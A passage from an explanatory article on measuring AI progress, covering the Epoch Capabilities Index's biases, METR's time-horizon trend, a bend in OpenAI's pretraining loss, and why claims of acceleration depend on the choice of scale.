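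Its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs, while Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham in which two numbers accounted for most of the variation among benchmarks. One was close to general ability, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics.

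Epoch publishes separate indices for some subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The general ranking would therefore mislead someone choosing a model to write software. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software had lasted through most generations, although its lag in mathematics may be shrinking.

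These differences of a few points matter when comparing the leading models, but hardly matter when comparing GPT-4 with a model 40 points higher. A single scale works much worse if it includes people. Most people find the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA nearly impossible, while many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty fits both people and models.

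The general score also depends on the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues believe their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the ability estimates, even though the questions and answers were the same. Fitting results for individual questions would avoid this, but developers seldom publish them. Users interested in particular kinds of work can choose their own benchmarks or weights, but they would have fewer results to connect the models.

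### Choosing, linking and training for the tests

Epoch prefers benchmarks that are not yet saturated, and people who build benchmarks often look for tasks that current models fail. This can bias the comparison between old and new models. Suppose models A and B are equally good, each answers half of a pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a test's creators keep only the questions that A failed, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores about 50%. The index would count this as evidence that B is stronger, and if B came out after A, the difference would look like progress.

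Epoch replies that nobody sets the difficulties by hand, because they are calculated from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also refitted the scale 100 times, dropping random benchmarks each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 originally, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend, but dropping benchmarks at random cannot reveal a bias that most of them share. A more direct check would be to rate each model only on benchmarks that existed before it, although those are also the most likely to be in its training data.

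The links between eras are weakest at the ends of the scale. The data include few models from before 2023, and developers rarely run old tests on new models. With the early results included, the fit puts the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 1.0 unit and the improvement from an early GPT-3 model to GPT-4 at only 0.6, contrary to many users' impressions. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have underestimated the later jump because other strong models came out in between, but they also warn that the early estimates are unreliable. At the other end, most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks. These scores show that the benchmarks are hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably exaggerates their difficulty.

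The analysis excluded models with three or fewer benchmark results. A looser rule gave similar ability estimates overall but more outliers, so the individual scores of models with few results need the most caution.

Training for the tests is harder to detect. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks for which at least one of eight large developers had reported results with ten for which none had. If developers were training for the tests they publicise, models should look stronger on the first group. Models did look stronger on it, by 0.12 units on average, which is about 3 ECI points or a fifth of a year's progress. But random divisions of the benchmarks produced differences at least this large 10% to 37% of the time, depending on the anchor, so the result is not statistically significant.

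With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a real effect of this size. It could also miss training for tests that developers never mention in public. If every model gained 3 points, the ranking would not change, but 3 points is more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch accepts that the index can overestimate models trained for its benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models trail closed ones.

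## Do the measures agree on how fast AI is improving?

Log loss, the pooled indices and METR's time horizon all show newer models doing better than older ones, but they differ on whether and when the improvement sped up. They disagree partly because they measure different kinds of progress, and partly because of their scales. Comparing two rates of progress requires assuming that a step near the top of a scale is worth the same as a step lower down.

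### Eight curves fitted to four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises by the same amount each time the horizon doubles. Epoch built the other two with item response models, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

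Epoch fitted eight curves of score against date to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line that could change slope once, at whichever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a very slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

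A more flexible curve can usually fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves on forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error on releases in the following six months, then added the next result and repeated. For the ECI, the first forecast used only models released up to June 2024. Epoch also dropped single observations, or a tenth of the data at a time, to see whether the same curve still forecast best.

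On three of the four measures, the single line gave worse forecasts than curves that allowed for acceleration. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best across those three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the data don't show whether the pace rose once or keeps rising. The pair of lines is also awkward for forecasting because it requires knowing whether the next model will be a reasoning model.

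WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line forecast its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. This is weak evidence against acceleration because the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well, so other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

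In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked only for a bend in the record score. It found that the ECI record began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that the time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch connects both changes to reasoning models, but the first one came out in September 2024, five months after the bend in the ECI. The estimated date of that bend may be wrong. In Epoch's data, the record hardly moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 (125.8) to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (127.3), and GPT-4's interval ran from 114.6 to 132.7. An error of a few points in GPT-4's score would change both the date and the size of the bend.

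The size of the speed-up also depends on which periods are compared. *METR Time Horizons* contrasts METR's original doubling time of 7 months with one of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 onwards. That raises growth from 3.3 times a year to roughly 10 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, this is a 100% speed-up, compared with the 40% Epoch found on the same scale.

Errors in the human task times probably don't explain the rapid growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody had timed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. A bias that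 grows with difficulty could change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

### One record, several companies

The record on an index is the score of whichever company leads at the time, so it can start rising faster even if no company speeds up. Suppose one company is 10 points ahead of a rival and gains 10 points a year, while the rival gains 20. The rival catches up after one year, so the record rises by 10 points in the first year and by 20 in each year after that.

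In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a related argument about the ECI. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024 and then dominated the record. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their rate of improvement also about doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

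Many people attribute the second bend to AI agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests it may be the same speed-up from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic about a year later. If so, each company has sped up once, and the record is not now growing at four times its original rate. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and both explanations could be partly right.

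Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration vary widely depending on where the analyst puts the bend in the trend line. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found that with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of improvement on its internal index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times. With the bend at Opus 4.6, one release later, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times. The 67.4 figure depended on a jump over only two months.

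METR later published a chart of Anthropic's index that included unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew it without trend lines and with different groups of models. METR had argued that a single jump could not explain the data. According to dprkay, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. That would be reassuring to anyone worried about runaway progress, because a jump, unlike a steeper slope, does not keep widening the gap from the old trend.

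### The bend in OpenAI's loss

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's loss record, leaving out its unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10.

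The choice of models can change the trend, as GPT-4.5 shows. It came out in February 2025 with a loss well below that of other models from around that time, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released over a year later, scored about the same. If the trend runs only through the larger advances, loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a fourfold acceleration that starts a year earlier.

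According to Techkoll, METR sees no matching bend in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The ECI record covers the whole industry, so OpenAI's progress might not show up in it. Anthropic's index has scores for individual OpenAI models, however, and they don't show a bend either:

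| Period | Fall in OpenAI's loss, per year | Gain on Anthropic's index, per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 (May 2024 to April 2025) | 0.002 | 24 points |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (April 2025 to November 2026) | 0.089 | 17 points |

Loss fell about 40 times as fast in the second period, but the index rose more slowly. This may be partly because the change to reasoning models produced a one-time gain in the first period.

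Growth in the ECI may have sped up a little. The record score rose 20 points, from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, compared with an estimated 15.5 points a year before that. Epoch changed its statistical method in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A modest change would also be hard to detect so soon. If the pace had risen from 15 to 20 points a year in February 2026, the record would be less than 4 points higher by November than at the old pace, which is about the margin of error on a leading model's score. A sevenfold change would have been obvious, because the record would be rising by more than 100 points a year.

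### Why the loss curve might have bent

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI got much better at pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a new base model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's trend. Once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, it could apply its accumulated research and use computing power it could not exploit before. If gw is right, the steep slope partly reflects one company catching up, and there is little reason to extend it far into the future.

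Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, partly because developers now train more heavily on code like OpenAI's test text. This training would lower the loss but barely change the ECI, which would explain the discrepancy even if the pace of general progress had not changed.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer indirect support for taking this seriously. They trained small models on combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then worked out how much more computation the older versions would have needed for the same results. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Because the training data varied, Patel and Han ruled out comparing the models by loss on a fixed text and used the average of ten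 benchmarks instead. OpenAI's chart does compare models by loss on a fixed text, although their training data probably changed a great deal.

Their models were tiny by current standards, and they think data quality may matter less for large ones. A gradual shift towards code would also change the loss gradually, so Ord's explanation of a sharp bend requires an abrupt change in the data. OpenAI could have made such a change when it overhauled its pretraining. In that case gw's explanation and Ord's would both be partly true, and the chart alone would not show how much each contributed.

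The small size of the test text is a weaker explanation, because it affects all the losses in much the same way and so has little effect on the slope. A change in tokenisation could have exaggerated the bend but is unlikely to have created it. If OpenAI's chart does not correct for the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, and that tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, then the loss per token is about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would have been 0.859 in the old units. The chart would then understate progress in 2024, and correcting it would reduce the sevenfold acceleration to roughly fourfold. Tokenisation could explain the rest only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again in early 2026.

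Anthropic's record is the best evidence that Ord's explanation is incomplete, because it comes from another company and a different text. According to Anthropic's published figures, its loss fell by about 0.02 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, then about twice as fast until November. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in 2026, though a less clear one than OpenAI's, and that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The last Anthropic model is unreleased, so it appears earlier on the chart than it would by release date, which makes the recent fall look faster. Ivanov's results for open models, which barely depended on the choice of text, are weaker evidence against Ord's explanation.

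A fifth possibility is that the loss really did fall faster but the relation between loss and ability changed. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed a version of this in a short note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in their base loss and in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Benchmarks let models write as much as they need, so gains in this skill raise the ECI without changing the loss. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's progress has come from lower loss and better use of tokens in proportions that have varied over time.

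That fits the years up to 2025, when loss was flat and scores rose. It is less convincing for 2026 unless progress from the other source slowed sharply. Suppose the index was gaining 15 points a year, 2 of them from falling loss. If the loss then falls seven times as fast and contributes 14 points, everything else can contribute only 1 point, down from 13, if the total is to stay at 15. OpenAI may have moved researchers and computing power from post-training to pretraining, but such an exact offset would be quite a coincidence. It seems more likely that the loss on OpenAI's code somewhat overstates the recent gain.

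OpenAI could settle much of this by running the same 13 base models on several kinds of new text and publishing the bits per byte for each. If a bend appeared on news, fiction and scientific papers as well as code, it would be hard to dismiss as an artefact.

### What an equal step means

Even a perfect record of scores would leave a harder problem. A straight line means steady progress only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of something, which is true of degrees Celsius but not of places in a race. An invented series of five models, released a year apart and tested on questions of equal difficulty, shows what can go wrong:

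| Year | Ability (log-odds of passing) | Odds of passing | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 20.1 | 95% |
| 5 | 4 | 54.6 | 98% |

The three columns contain the same information and rank the models in the same order, but progress is steady in the first, accelerates in the second and slows in the third. We can't tell from the test results which column is right.

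Real measures have the same ambiguity. METR later put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes, slightly below its earlier estimate of 320, and that of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the gain of 426 between the two models was larger than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, it was 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Most people would find doublings the more sensible measure, but that preference comes from a judgement about what progress ought to look like, not from the data.

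Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to do it. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes and o3 had one of about two hours, so the leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in horizons in those years may be due more to the small rise in difficulty across that range than to improvement in the models.

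In 2026, some critics argued that there is no good y-axis for plotting general capability. Each measure has a definite unit, such as nats of loss, odds of winning a vote or hours of human work. None of these is a unit of capability, and nobody knows the curve that would convert any of them into capability. Equal steps on the ECI, for example, are equal only under the logistic curve it assumes.

The critics also doubt that the 2024 bends in the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other. Many of the harder benchmarks introduced around that time test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. If these tests separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests separated older models, steady improvement could look like acceleration on any scale that combines old and new tests. METR's scale combines short and long tasks, so it could have the same fault.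 The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for much of this, but only if the logistic curve fits all of them.

One reply is that a scale's predictions can justify treating its steps as equal. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed about the halfway point between freezing and boiling, and neither was obviously right. Physicists came to prefer a scale that made the laws of gases and heat simple. Elo ratings have a similar justification in chess, since a 100-point lead predicts about the same result between two beginners as between two masters. Fithian tests time horizons this way, and the recalculated estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's.

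Predicting pass rates isn't enough to determine a scale, though, because anyone can replace the abilities in the first column with the odds in the second, adjust the formula to match and predict exactly the same pass rates. The reason to prefer one scale is that a single simple rule works along its whole length, but a rule about passing benchmark questions justifies equal steps only for passing benchmark questions. Measuring whether AI's effect on scientific research is accelerating requires a scale that predicts research output, and the ECI has not been shown to do that in equal steps. The critics are right about capability in general, but researchers can still make narrower claims, such as that the length of software tasks models can finish is doubling faster than before.

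### Claims that survive a change of scale

Stretching or squeezing a measure's scale doesn't change the order of the models or the dates on which records were broken. For example, if one model beats another on the ECI, it still does after every score is squared or replaced by its logarithm.

Time gaps between models also stay the same when the scale changes. GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5's loss about 14 months later, whether the loss is expressed in nats, perplexity or any other scale computed from it. If followers used to match the leading model after a year and now take six months, they are catching up faster on any of these scales. But dates alone cannot show that the leading models are improving faster, because reaching one milestone in twelve months and the next in six is a speed-up only if the two steps were equally large.

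Claims about the size or speed of improvement, such as "twice as fast", "the biggest jump yet" and "slowing down", depend on the choice of scale, as does any gentle upward curve.

A sharp bend is an intermediate case. Over a short enough stretch, any smooth change of scale multiplies all the steps by nearly the same factor, so the ratio of the slopes just before and just after the bend hardly changes. When the models are far apart, the ratio can change a lot. Suppose the invented series had risen by one unit a year until year 3 and by two units the year after. The yearly gain in odds would grow tenfold, from 4.7 to 47, while the gain in pass rate would shrink from 15 points to 10.

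The bend in OpenAI's losses holds up reasonably well under a change of scale because the losses are close enough together. If the scale is the logarithm of the loss above a floor of 0.6, the slope becomes about 10 times as steep after February 2026, instead of 7 times. Rescaling also can't bring the loss into line with the capability indices, because GPT-4.5 is ahead of o3 on loss but behind it on Anthropic's index, and stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it.
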